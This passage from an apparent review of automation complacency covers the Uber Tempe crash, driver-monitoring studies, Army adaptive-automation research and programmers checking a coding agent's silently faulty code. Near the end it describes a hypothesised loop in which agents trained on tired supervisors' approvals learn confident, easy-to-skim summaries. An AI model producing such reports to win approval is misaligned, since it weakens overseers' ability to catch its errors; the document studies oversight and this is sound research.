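The NTSB analysed the safety driver's gaze during the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road one lap before the crash. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. With a margin of 2.7 seconds, any of the seven could have led to a collision if it had come at the wrong moment.

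Investigators also used the recordings to check her account. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the video showed her putting a phone in the console before the trip, her streaming account had played a television show throughout the drive, and the tablet had logged no input from her.

Even this evidence involves some inference, because the safety driver's phone was out of the camera's view. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that she had spent 34% of the time looking at her phone, but the video shows only that she looked towards the place where she had put it. The streaming records strongly support the inference that she was looking at the phone, though they don't show how much of each look she spent watching the show.

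Nobody can now measure the safety driver's situation awareness before the crash. She looked at the road between glances away from it, and she may have understood the traffic each time or barely taken it in. In a simulation, an experimenter could have paused the scene and asked her what was ahead. An interview after a fatal crash is a poor substitute, because by then she knew what she had missed and had reason to defend herself.

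Her mental workload is equally uncertain. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the operator. This is true of the job overall, but for the last 19 minutes the tablet required nothing from her and she did not touch it. She may have had too little to do, or may have found it tiring to keep watching, as people in vigilance experiments do. The NTSB ruled out fatigue based on her hours of sleep and how she seemed to witnesses, but these are weak evidence of how much strain monitoring caused her.

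### Complacency as a cause and as a label

The operator's behaviour meets Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency because she was supervising automation, she watched far less than Uber's rules required, and someone died as a result. Looking away for 26.5 seconds was too long by any reasonable standard, so Moray's objection that researchers must first establish how much monitoring is enough hardly applies here.

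The NTSB treats complacency as a cause, calling the safety driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It gives two definitions of complacency in a footnote. The older one is based on self-satisfaction, which could in principle explain her behaviour, but nobody measured how satisfied she felt. The other is insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. Complacency in this second sense can't explain why she paid too little attention, because it only describes the fact that she did.

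Landsberg asked why anyone would behave as the safety driver did, pointed to her 73 successful trips and answered "Automation complacency!" He gave the same answer for Uber's decision to remove the second person. The two cases have little in common except that nothing had yet gone badly wrong, and critics of folk concepts object to labels this broad.

Researchers on automated driving had not made much use of the concept of complacency either. In *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016) found 43 articles that made claims about how at least two of 15 psychological concepts affect each other. Complacency appeared in so few of these links that they left it out of their model. This suggests that the term came with little tested theory about drivers, although the count measures how often researchers used a concept rather than whether it is valid.

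If Uber had kept video of the operator's earlier trips, investigators could have partly tested this explanation by checking whether she looked away more as she gained experience with the automation. An increase would support the idea that the automation's reliability had made her complacent. If she had watched television from her first week, or did so when driving her own car, the cause would probably be something else. The NTSB reports no such comparison.

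The conditions of the job explain more. Uber asked one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself successfully, for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, and seldom checked whether the operator was watching. Managers caught 18 people using phones despite so few checks, which suggests a wider problem. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, and would have discouraged the operator from watching television.

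The conditions don't explain everything, though. The operator knew the rule against phones, and other people doing the same job may have kept it.

### Failures in a driving simulator

Experiments can test whether drivers miss failures when no phone is involved. In 1999 Dick de Waard and three colleagues published a simulator study of 20 people on an automated highway, where cars drive themselves in closely spaced groups. At one point the automation malfunctioned, and drivers had to take control of their speed to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from another car. De Waard reports in later lecture slides, *Automatisch rijden*, that half of them did not respond at all.

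The study had only 20 participants, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Participants rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the study, so some of those who did nothing may have seen the danger and expected the car to handle it. A more attentive operator in Tempe could have made the same mistake.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, studied the gradual decline in drivers' ability to detect hazards. Drivers sat in a simulated car that steered itself and watched for hazards its automation could not detect, namely cars stopped at junctions with their front ends sticking out into the lane. By the end of the drive, they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start and generally reacted more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

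The same researchers then tested 60 drivers for 40 minutes, after taking away their phones and watches. Detection fell mainly from the first ten minutes to the second ten. It was also worse when stopped cars appeared more often, or when drivers could not predict which side of the road the cars would be on. The researchers concluded that monitoring overloads people, because if the drivers had been bored, they should have done better with more to do.

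Drivers in the second experiment rated their workload well above the midpoint of the NASA-TLX, whereas de Waard's drivers reported less effort with automation than without it. The tasks probably account for the difference. Greenlee and colleagues made people inspect a stopped car every two or four seconds, and each car was visible through fog for a third of a second. De Waard's drivers could sit back until something went wrong. NASA-TLX ratings did not differ between the easier and harder versions of the second experiment, even though detection rates differed, so drivers may not notice when monitoring becomes too much for them.

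Few real roads demand inspection as constant as the experiments did, and Herzberg was in plain view for several seconds. The operator missed Herzberg because she was looking away from the road, not because her ability to recognise hazards had declined. The experiments are more relevant to Uber's expectation that operators who obeyed the rules could supervise the car alone for hours. If detection can decline within 20 minutes, banning phones would not keep a lone operator reliable for that long.

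### A month on real roads

Ordinary drivers also look away more once they are used to automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car centred in its lane but requires the driver to supervise. At first the volunteers were about as attentive with it as without it. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using it as they had been at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (The Truth About Cars, 2020) quotes Reagan as saying that by then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands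 off the wheel as when driving manually.

Drivers using only cruise control, which automates speed and following distance, were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less. They still had to steer, which may have kept them watching, as it seemed to in the robot-arm experiment.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a second trial, which followed 29 drivers in three groups. It again found more distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in manual driving, but the pattern varied between groups. Members of one group were distracted from the beginning, so they did not become more distracted over the month. They spent more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on other activities, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

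That is close to the Tempe operator's 34%, although the two figures measure different things. The similarity makes her behaviour look less exceptional and makes an explanation based only on her character less convincing. But these drivers chose when to turn the automation on. If they chose easy stretches of road, where a glance at a phone seems safer, the automation may not have caused all of the difference.

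### Systems that monitor the driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by having the car monitor them. In a separate study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while researchers recorded how often its Autopilot system issued attention reminders and stronger warnings. Drivers can meet such a system's requirements by nudging the steering wheel, and some in the study did other things while still meeting them. IIHS president David Harkey said in a statement republished by the Colorado Department of Transportation that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

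Drivers have a harder time passing an attention check without watching the road when a camera tracks their gaze. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, so managers no longer had to look for violations themselves.

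How much a chime would help depends greatly on the exact length of "several seconds". A chime after three seconds would have sounded three seconds before the Tempe crash. Allowing for the distance the car needed to stop, the operator would have had about 1.8 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. A chime after five seconds would have sounded at about the moment she looked up. A shorter limit gives more protection, but it also interrupts drivers during harmless glances, so they could learn to ignore the chime. A limit on single glances also does not restrict the total time spent looking down. A driver could look down for two seconds out of every four without triggering a three-second alarm.

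Another approach is to leave the driver part of the work. Some systems stay on when the driver steers a little, while others switch off and must be turned back on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla cars with partial automation. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Mueller suggests that people may hesitate to steer if they then have to turn the system back on. But the survey relied on owners' predictions of their own behavior, and buyers of different makes may differ in how cautiously they drive.

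## Twenty-four Army aviators: measuring workload, awareness and trust together

After the Tempe crash, nobody could establish how hard the operator had been working or how much she had understood. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) measured both, along with trust, in 24 US Army aviators as they worked in a laboratory. The aviators averaged about 2,590 flying hours. Using 27 measures, the researchers concluded that automation works best when it asks before taking over a task and does not explain itself. Their published averages support asking first much better than they support leaving out explanations.

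### Automation that steps in when work piles up

The adaptive automation in this study took over tasks when an aviator's workload was too high and gave them back when it was too low. A real system might estimate workload from bodily signals, but the researchers thought this was not yet feasible, so they used a computer model instead.

The aviators did four tasks in the Army's version of MATB. They tracked a target and managed fuel, as in the 1993 experiment, and also responded to warning lights and retuned radios when they heard their call sign. The model had a workload estimate for each of 192 combinations of tasks. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the system picked the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system picked a task to return to the aviator.

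Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions, which combined two kinds of display with two kinds of handoff:

- **Display:** the explanatory display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the limits, and let aviators adjust how the system made decisions. The plain display had only a switch for each task.
- **Handoff:** in voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided. In forced sessions, the system made the change itself and the aviator could not overrule it.

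The automation's target score was 80 out of 100 on each task (85 for tracking), about as good as a beginner or slightly better. The researchers call this score the automation's reliability, although it is not the share of cases handled correctly. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version in which the automation responded correctly to every warning light, but late enough to lower its score to the target. For the study with the aviators, the researchers added some visible mistakes, such as a burst of static after a wrong radio setting.

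### Ratings, scores, pupils and heartbeats

The researchers sorted their measures into three groups:

- **Mental workload:** the NASA-TLX after each session, a single rating from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, a score for each task, a coefficient for how efficiently aviators handled the tasks together, the model's own estimate, pupil size and heart rhythm.
- **Situation awareness:** SAGAT questions on perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of SART, two measures of how evenly aviators spread their gaze, and how often they looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks.
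- **Trust:** ratings of the automation's performance and of how well the aviator understood it, the share of time aviators left to the automation, and how much they looked at each of the four tasks while it was automated.

Pupils widen when people think hard, but they also respond to light. The extra panel changed the screen's brightness, so the researchers recorded each aviator's resting pupil size with each display and measured changes from that baseline.

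The heart measure is the ratio of slow to fast variations in the time between beats, which are small. Researchers often interpret a higher ratio as strain, on the theory that the slow variations partly reflect nerves that prepare the body for action and the fast ones reflect nerves that calm it. That interpretation is disputed, and breathing also affects the ratio. In this study the ratio averaged 13% to 24% lower during the sessions than at rest. The usual interpretation would therefore imply, implausibly, that the aviators were under less strain while doing four tasks at once than while sitting still.

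Gaze is also ambiguous because the same glance at the fuel task could raise an aviator's awareness score and lower their trust score. The researchers counted frequent looks at the task as good awareness, but counted time spent looking at it while it was automated as low trust.

### What the handoffs and displays changed

These are some of the averages from the four kinds of session. Task scores run up to 100, and a higher multitasking coefficient means better multitasking.

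| Measure | Plain, forced | Plain, voluntary | Explanatory, forced | Explanatory, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking coefficient | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| SAGAT perception | 62% | 51% | 66% | 60% |
| SAGAT comprehension | 70% | 85% | 57% | 82% |
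| SAGAT projection | 21% | 36% | 72% | 54% |
| Gaze on fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handoffs raised average comprehension from about 64% to 84%. Partial eta squared measures the size of such effects as the share of variation an effect accounts for after setting aside other sources, such as lasting differences between people. It was 0.63 for comprehension and 0.58 for the awareness measures combined.

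Part of this gain may come from a comprehension question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. An aviator who had turned on the automation would probably remember, but one whose system had acted alone would have had to notice. Knowing which tasks were automated is a real benefit of asking the aviator first, but it does not show that the aviators understood the rest of the situation better. They did worse on perception questions in voluntary sessions, averaging about 56% instead of 64%.

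The radio score rose from 44 to 69 with voluntary handoffs, an effect size of 0.65. Aviators may have done better because they could hand over the radios whenever they wanted, while in forced sessions they got help with the radios only when the system chose that task.

Vogl and colleagues expected explanatory displays to lower workload but concluded that the displays raised it, with an effect of 0.35 on the combined workload measures. Only two of the ten measures, the multitasking coefficient and the warning-light score, changed reliably on their own. The researchers write that the displays made both worse, but both are better in their published averages.

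A sign error could explain the contradiction. Before the analysis, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. When interpreting the results, they seem to have taken a high reversed score to mean good multitasking. Swapped column headings are a less likely explanation, because the comprehension averages match the written conclusions. If the published averages are right, the explanatory displays helped aviators multitask, and the study has no good evidence that the displays raised workload. The NASA-TLX averages for the two displays were almost identical.

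The projection results have the same problem. The researchers write that plain displays helped aviators anticipate events, but the average projection score was 29% with plain displays and 63% with explanatory ones. In their closing section, they instead credit the explanatory displays with supporting projection.

Comprehension was consistently lower with explanatory displays, at 70% compared with about 78% for plain ones, an effect size of 0.35. Most of the loss came in forced sessions, where comprehension fell from 70% to 57%. In voluntary sessions it fell only from 85% to 82%.

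The researchers recommend plain displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aircraft. But in their own averages, explanatory displays with voluntary handoffs look at least as good, with better multitasking, radio work and projection, and slightly worse comprehension. Designers should wait for someone to recheck the data before removing the explanations.

### Trust or complacency

Vogl and colleagues also concluded that the type of handoff affects trust, with an effect of 0.34 on the trust measures combined. Only one of the seven measures, the share of looking time spent on the fuel task while it was automated, changed reliably on its own. It was about 13% in voluntary sessions and 26% in forced ones. Aviators' trust ratings and the share of time they left to the automation hardly differed.

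When aviators looked at the automation less, the researchers interpreted this as well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that suits how good the automation is. But complacent people also look at automation less. To distinguish the two, they would have needed either a standard for how often an aviator should check a fuel system that scores 80 out of 100, or a count of the automation's mistakes that aviators missed. They had neither, so they measured complacency only indirectly, and a well-calibrated aviator and a complacent one could have received the same score.

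Forced handoffs may also attract attention for reasons unrelated to trust. When a task is handed off without warning, the aviator has to find out what happened and work out when the task will come back. An aviator who chose the handoff already knows what happened and can decide when to take the task back. The automation was in use for only about a tenth of the time on average, so the gaze figures come from a small part of each session.

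### Did the measures agree?

The ten workload measures overlapped only partly, as did the ten awareness measures. Vogl and colleagues used principal component analysis, which combines measures that rise and fall together into fewer scores, called components. They needed seven components to capture 94% of the variation in the workload measures, and seven to capture 92% for the awareness measures. Ten measures of a single quantity would need only one or two components, while ten completely unrelated measures would need nine or ten.

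A designer's conclusions would therefore depend on the choice of measure. The ratings, pupils and heart rhythm showed no reliable effect of either design feature. A designer would choose voluntary handoffs based on the radio score, but explanatory displays based on the multitasking coefficient. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* discusses this kind of disagreement between ratings, bodily signals and performance, and questions whether all three reflect a single quantity called workload. Poor measurement could also explain the disagreement, and the heart results suggest that it played a part here.

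SART scores did not change reliably either, although SAGAT scores changed a great deal. This fits Endsley's finding that people's ratings of their own awareness are a poor guide to what they know. The Army researchers also treated a high SART demand rating as a sign of good awareness, but SART's formula subtracts demand. Demand arguably belongs with the workload measures.

With 24 people, only fairly large effects can reach statistical significance. In this design, partial eta squared depends on $F$, a statistic that compares the average effect with how much it varies from person to person:

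$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F}{F + 23}$$

$F$ must reach about 4.28 to pass the usual 5% threshold, which corresponds to an effect size of 0.16. The study would therefore miss most small effects, and those that pass will tend to look larger than they are, as Bakdash and colleagues found in studies of awareness and performance.

A large effect size can come from a small change. The display had an effect size of 0.55 on how evenly aviators spread their gaze over the whole screen, but the averages were 0.86 in three kinds of session and 0.87 in the fourth. The difference was tiny but consistent across aviators.

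The researchers tested 27 measures for three effects each (display, handoff and the combination of the two), which made 81 tests. About four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Eighteen were significant after a correction for multiple testing, so most of those are probably not flukes.

They also trained a statistical model to tell from the workload measures which display an aviator had used. Tested on aviators left out of its training, it was right for 93 of the 96 sessions. The display clearly affected the workload measures, but the model's accuracy does not show that workload rose, because it could have been just as accurate if workload had fallen.

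### Whether workload and awareness move together

Workload and awareness may move in opposite directions, because both draw on the same limited attention and a busy person has less to spare for keeping track of things. But they may also rise and fall together, because staying aware takes work and someone who has not noticed a problem may feel little strain.

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles in a simulated space-station inspection. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. They measured workload with ratings and with a secondary task. Awareness was related to only one of these measures for half the participants, to neither for 30%, and to both for only about one in five. An adaptive system that used high workload as a sign of low awareness would be right on average but wrong about many individual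 operators.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a closer connection. Its 18 participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone and reported which nearby vehicles were closing in on it. Threats to the car could come from eight positions on the ground, and threats to the drone from 14 positions at three heights. Participants rated their workload higher and their awareness lower with the drone. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX correlated with the demand part of SART at between 0.55 and 0.90 in all six versions of the task.

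These correlations may mainly reflect the overlap between SART and workload questionnaires. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of control room operators' ratings in which SART's demand and supply dimensions grouped with several workload scales, while understanding formed a separate group.

The study also tested a vest that vibrated to indicate where each threat was coming from. The aviators had only the screens in some sessions, only the vest in others, and both in others. They rated their awareness higher with the vest, and their workload ratings did not change reliably. With the drone, their average awareness rating was 21.5 when they had only the vest and 16.0 when they had only the screens.

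They may have been right, since the vest pointed out the threats so they no longer had to find them. But if a real vest missed a threat, their confidence would be misplaced, and their ratings would not reveal the mistake. After each trial, participants also reported the number, positions and order of the threats. These reports could have served as an objective test, but the study used only the two questionnaires as outcome measures.

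### Estimating a supervisor's state without asking

A real adaptive system cannot stop every few minutes to give its operator a questionnaire. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (2022), Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues tried to predict questionnaire answers from things people did anyway. Fifteen people each made 12 simulated approaches to a space station. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button when a light changed and called out their fuel and distance. They then chose one of two voltage settings using a noisy gauge and a computer's recommendation, which was right three times out of four.

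The researchers estimated workload from how long the light went unanswered, awareness from the share of callouts people made, and trust from how quickly they settled on a voltage. To test the predictions on new people, they repeatedly left one participant out, fitted a statistical model to the rest and predicted that person's answers. They scored the trust and awareness predictions with $Q^2$, which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

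The behaviours alone were almost useless for predicting trust or awareness, with scores of −0.02 and 0.01. Adding information about the task and the person raised the best scores to 0.48 for trust and 0.51 for awareness. People rated workload on a ten-point scale, and the best model predicted the exact rating 37% of the time and came within one point 75% of the time.

The best awareness model used information such as the trial's difficulty and the person's steering accuracy, but not the callouts. That makes sense for predicting SART, which includes demand, but such a model could miss an operator who is steering well and has lost track of the fuel. The trust model predicted better when it included a score from Merritt and colleagues' complacency questionnaire. People who saw less point in monitoring automation reported more trust in the computer. This relates one questionnaire to another,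 so it still does not show that the complacency scale predicts checking.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) took on a harder task, predicting people's answers to factual questions about the situation. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) Thirty-one people did a version of MATB while wearing sensors that recorded brain waves, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time people answered 18 yes-or-no questions.

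The main models scored 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for overall awareness. Combining separate predictions from only the brain-wave and eye-tracking sensors raised the overall awareness score to 0.48, so the other four sensors may not be worth wearing.

These tests used new trials from people whose other trials were in the training data. Each awareness score was an average over three neighbouring trials, so a score held back for testing could share answers with scores used in training. Both kinds of overlap probably made the predictions look more accurate than they would be for someone new.

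In *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* (2025), the same three researchers tested models on people left out of training. The average error rose from 0.74 to 1.01 standard deviations for perception, from 0.76 to 1.06 for comprehension and from 0.69 to 0.92 for projection. If scores follow a bell curve, ignoring the sensors and always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.80, so the models did worse than that for new people. Information about people's backgrounds reduced the errors, but the researchers concluded that good predictions still depend on training data from the individual.

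Kintz, Clark and Anderson got better results using bodily signals without background information. Their models scored 0.58 for trust and 0.45 for workload on people whose data was not used in training. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, a closely related paper, describes a study of ten people who monitored a simulated spacecraft habitat. With so few people, one or two unusual participants could change the scores considerably.

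The Army could collect training data from each aviator, so that a model wouldn't have to work on people it wasn't trained on. But the data would have to come from flight or a good simulator, because a model trained on an aviator's brain waves during a desktop task might not work when the same aviator is flying low at night.

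## Programmers supervising a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes or edits code from a request in plain language, leaving the programmer to check the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code and recorded what they did before accepting it. When no warning revealed the fault, the programmers fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. But most of them had done some extra checking, so it isn't clear that complacency was the problem.

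### Correct, silently wrong and visibly wrong code

The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or the AI had been doing well. Others did not notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One said a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

In the main experiment, each participant did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote one function per task, such as one that merged overlapping class bookings. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before submitting the code, they had to make it pass automated checks that they could not see. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

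Each round included one task of each kind, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Correct code:** the function met the requirements and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the function broke a requirement but still passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the function failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. They also filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper and its appendices don't include the scores, so the study doesn't show how hard the supervision felt.

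### Why a passing check was not enough

In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges. An approved charge should add to the total, a refund should reduce it, and a cancelled charge should have no effect. The faulty code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. Some invented amounts show why this was easy to miss:

| Charges in the test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
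|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The faulty code would pass even a hundred tests if none of them included a refund. The programmer could find the defect only by testing a refund or by spotting the mistake while reading the code.

Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in the booking task, where the code correctly merged overlapping classes but also merged back-to-back ones. For example, a class from 9 to 10 and one from 10 to 11 became one booking from 9 to 11. Average confidence was high on both tasks, at 4.50 out of 5 for the charges and 4.08 for the bookings.

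Detection ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It is not an estimate of how many agent errors programmers miss at work.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

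People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they oversaw the agent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they learned their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a bug may have raised them. The ratings were also useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

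Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They probably spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the defect and testing the repair, rather than checking more carefully. The charges task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes.

When people fixed a defect, they also spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, which would appear as inactivity in a keystroke count.

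The sensors added little. Gaze seemed to differ between hits and misses when the researchers pooled everyone's data, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when they compared a hit and a miss from the same person. Heart and breathing measures did not separate hits from misses. These were averages over whole tasks, so they could have hidden a brief reaction to something suspicious.

### Where the checking broke down

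The researchers traced what participants did in each silent-defect task. The 43 failures divide as follows:

| How far the person got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Investigated a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

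In 37 of the 43 failures, people had done more than the study required, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which is quick, but an agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests.

Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although people were no more likely to do extra checking (92% and 91%). They recognised defects in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their checks also seemed better targeted, but that change could be due to chance.

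Practice may explain the improvement, or the feedback may have made people suspicious. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work seldom learn right away which defects they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

### A visible failure and the next task

The researchers expected a visible failure to make people check the next piece of code more carefully. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

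If this holds up, a single success can undo the effect of a failure. That would be less encouraging than the finding by Manzey and colleagues that an aid's failure affected people more than a period of good performance did. But only six people had a correct task in between. The paper's overall figures also imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, while these two groups account for 13. One more fix in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18%.

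Overall success rates were similar before and after people had seen a visible failure in the same round (39% and 40%). This comparison is also weak, because everyone repeated the same order in the second round, so half of the "before" cases came after a visible failure in the first round.

### Whether this was complacency

The participants were supervising an automated system, and faulty code got past them. To call this complacency, the researchers would also need a normative monitoring rate, a standard for how much checking is enough that weighs the effort of a check against the harm of a missed defect. They did not work one out. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes", and spending less effort on them may have been sensible.

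Researchers could have used the written requirements to define an adequate check in advance. For example, the brief for the charges task mentioned refunds, so an adequate check could have been defined as one that included a refund. The table of failures instead compares people's checks with the planted defect, which participants had no way of knowing about. The six cases in which people relied only on the required checks are the best candidates for complacency, because the researchers had warned that those checks were incomplete.

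The study also had no comparison condition in which programmers wrote the same functions unaided or reviewed a colleague's code. A programmer working alone might make the booking mistake and overlook it too, so the results don't show that using an agent caused the misses.

Skill is another possible explanation. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the trend is plausible because a beginner may check for as long as an expert and still not understand what the code does wrong.

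The conditions also differed from those that usually produce complacency. The agent was unreliable. Its first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, although participants didn't know about the silent defects at first. Participants also had no second task to attend to. In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure, but these programmers missed most of the silent defects even though they also had only one job.

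The most likely reason is that failures in code are harder to recognise. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer has moved, but a programmer can look at a line of code without realising that it ignores refunds. In Endsley's terms, many of the misses seem to be failures of comprehension, like those of the pilots who looked at an incorrect autopilot mode and did nothing.

### Making people answer for what they accept

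Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, blame unchecked AI output mainly on a lack of accountability. They ran six experiments in which 1,370 people in total imagined doing office work with AI. In the first, participants worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants were told to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others had to do only basic verification, and no manager would review the posts.

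People who felt less accountable scored higher on a complacency questionnaire, and people with higher scores accepted more of the faulty posts. Each extra point multiplied the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 1.75. Scores were not clearly related to whether people accepted the accurate posts.

The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. In the first experiment, accountability and previous experience with AI together explained only 7% of the variation in complacency scores. After allowing for those scores, feeling accountable had no reliable direct link with accepting or rejecting a post. The analysis also appears to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt rather than the instructions they received, so it is weaker evidence of causation. Someone who does only basic verification after being told that this is enough has met the standard and is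 not necessarily complacent.

In another experiment, low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when people had a complicated procedure to follow and other urgent work. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people monitor less well when they have several things to do.

In the last experiment, some people were judged on whether they followed procedure and others on their results. Complacency scores predicted a tendency to accept wrong output, but only among people judged on procedure. A rule that code must pass its automated checks is a procedure of this kind, and a programmer can follow it without asking whether the checks cover refunds.

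If the programmers had been held more accountable, those who relied on the required checks might have looked further, and some of the generic checks might have been more specific. Accountability would probably have helped less in the five cases where people had the evidence but misread it.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the ability to do it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skill and awareness to AI agents, which make the problem worse by producing plans, commands and code faster than anyone can review them.

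Developers often train AI models on signs of human approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Supervisors may then check the work even less, creating a feedback loop.

This paper's claim that skills fade is as convincing as Bainbridge's, but how fast this happens to programmers is unclear. The paper presents no new data, and some of the evidence it cites comes from people writing essays with AI or from programmers' descriptions of their own boredom. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. This is weak evidence against rapid skill loss, because frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with and 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect.

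The feedback loop is more speculative. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no case in which approvals from tired supervisors have changed how a coding agent behaves. They suggest looking for such a case by checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is already under way. This difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Participants in the coding experiment improved between the two rounds, which suggests that people can learn to check better, at least when they find out what they missed.

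Their practical proposals don't depend on the feedback loop. They recommend that programmers regularly work without AI, which resembles the period of manual work that improved monitoring in the flight simulation. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to count how many the supervisor catches, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that employers could misuse these measures to judge staff, and that people may adjust their work to score well on them.

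### What approvals and interruptions measure

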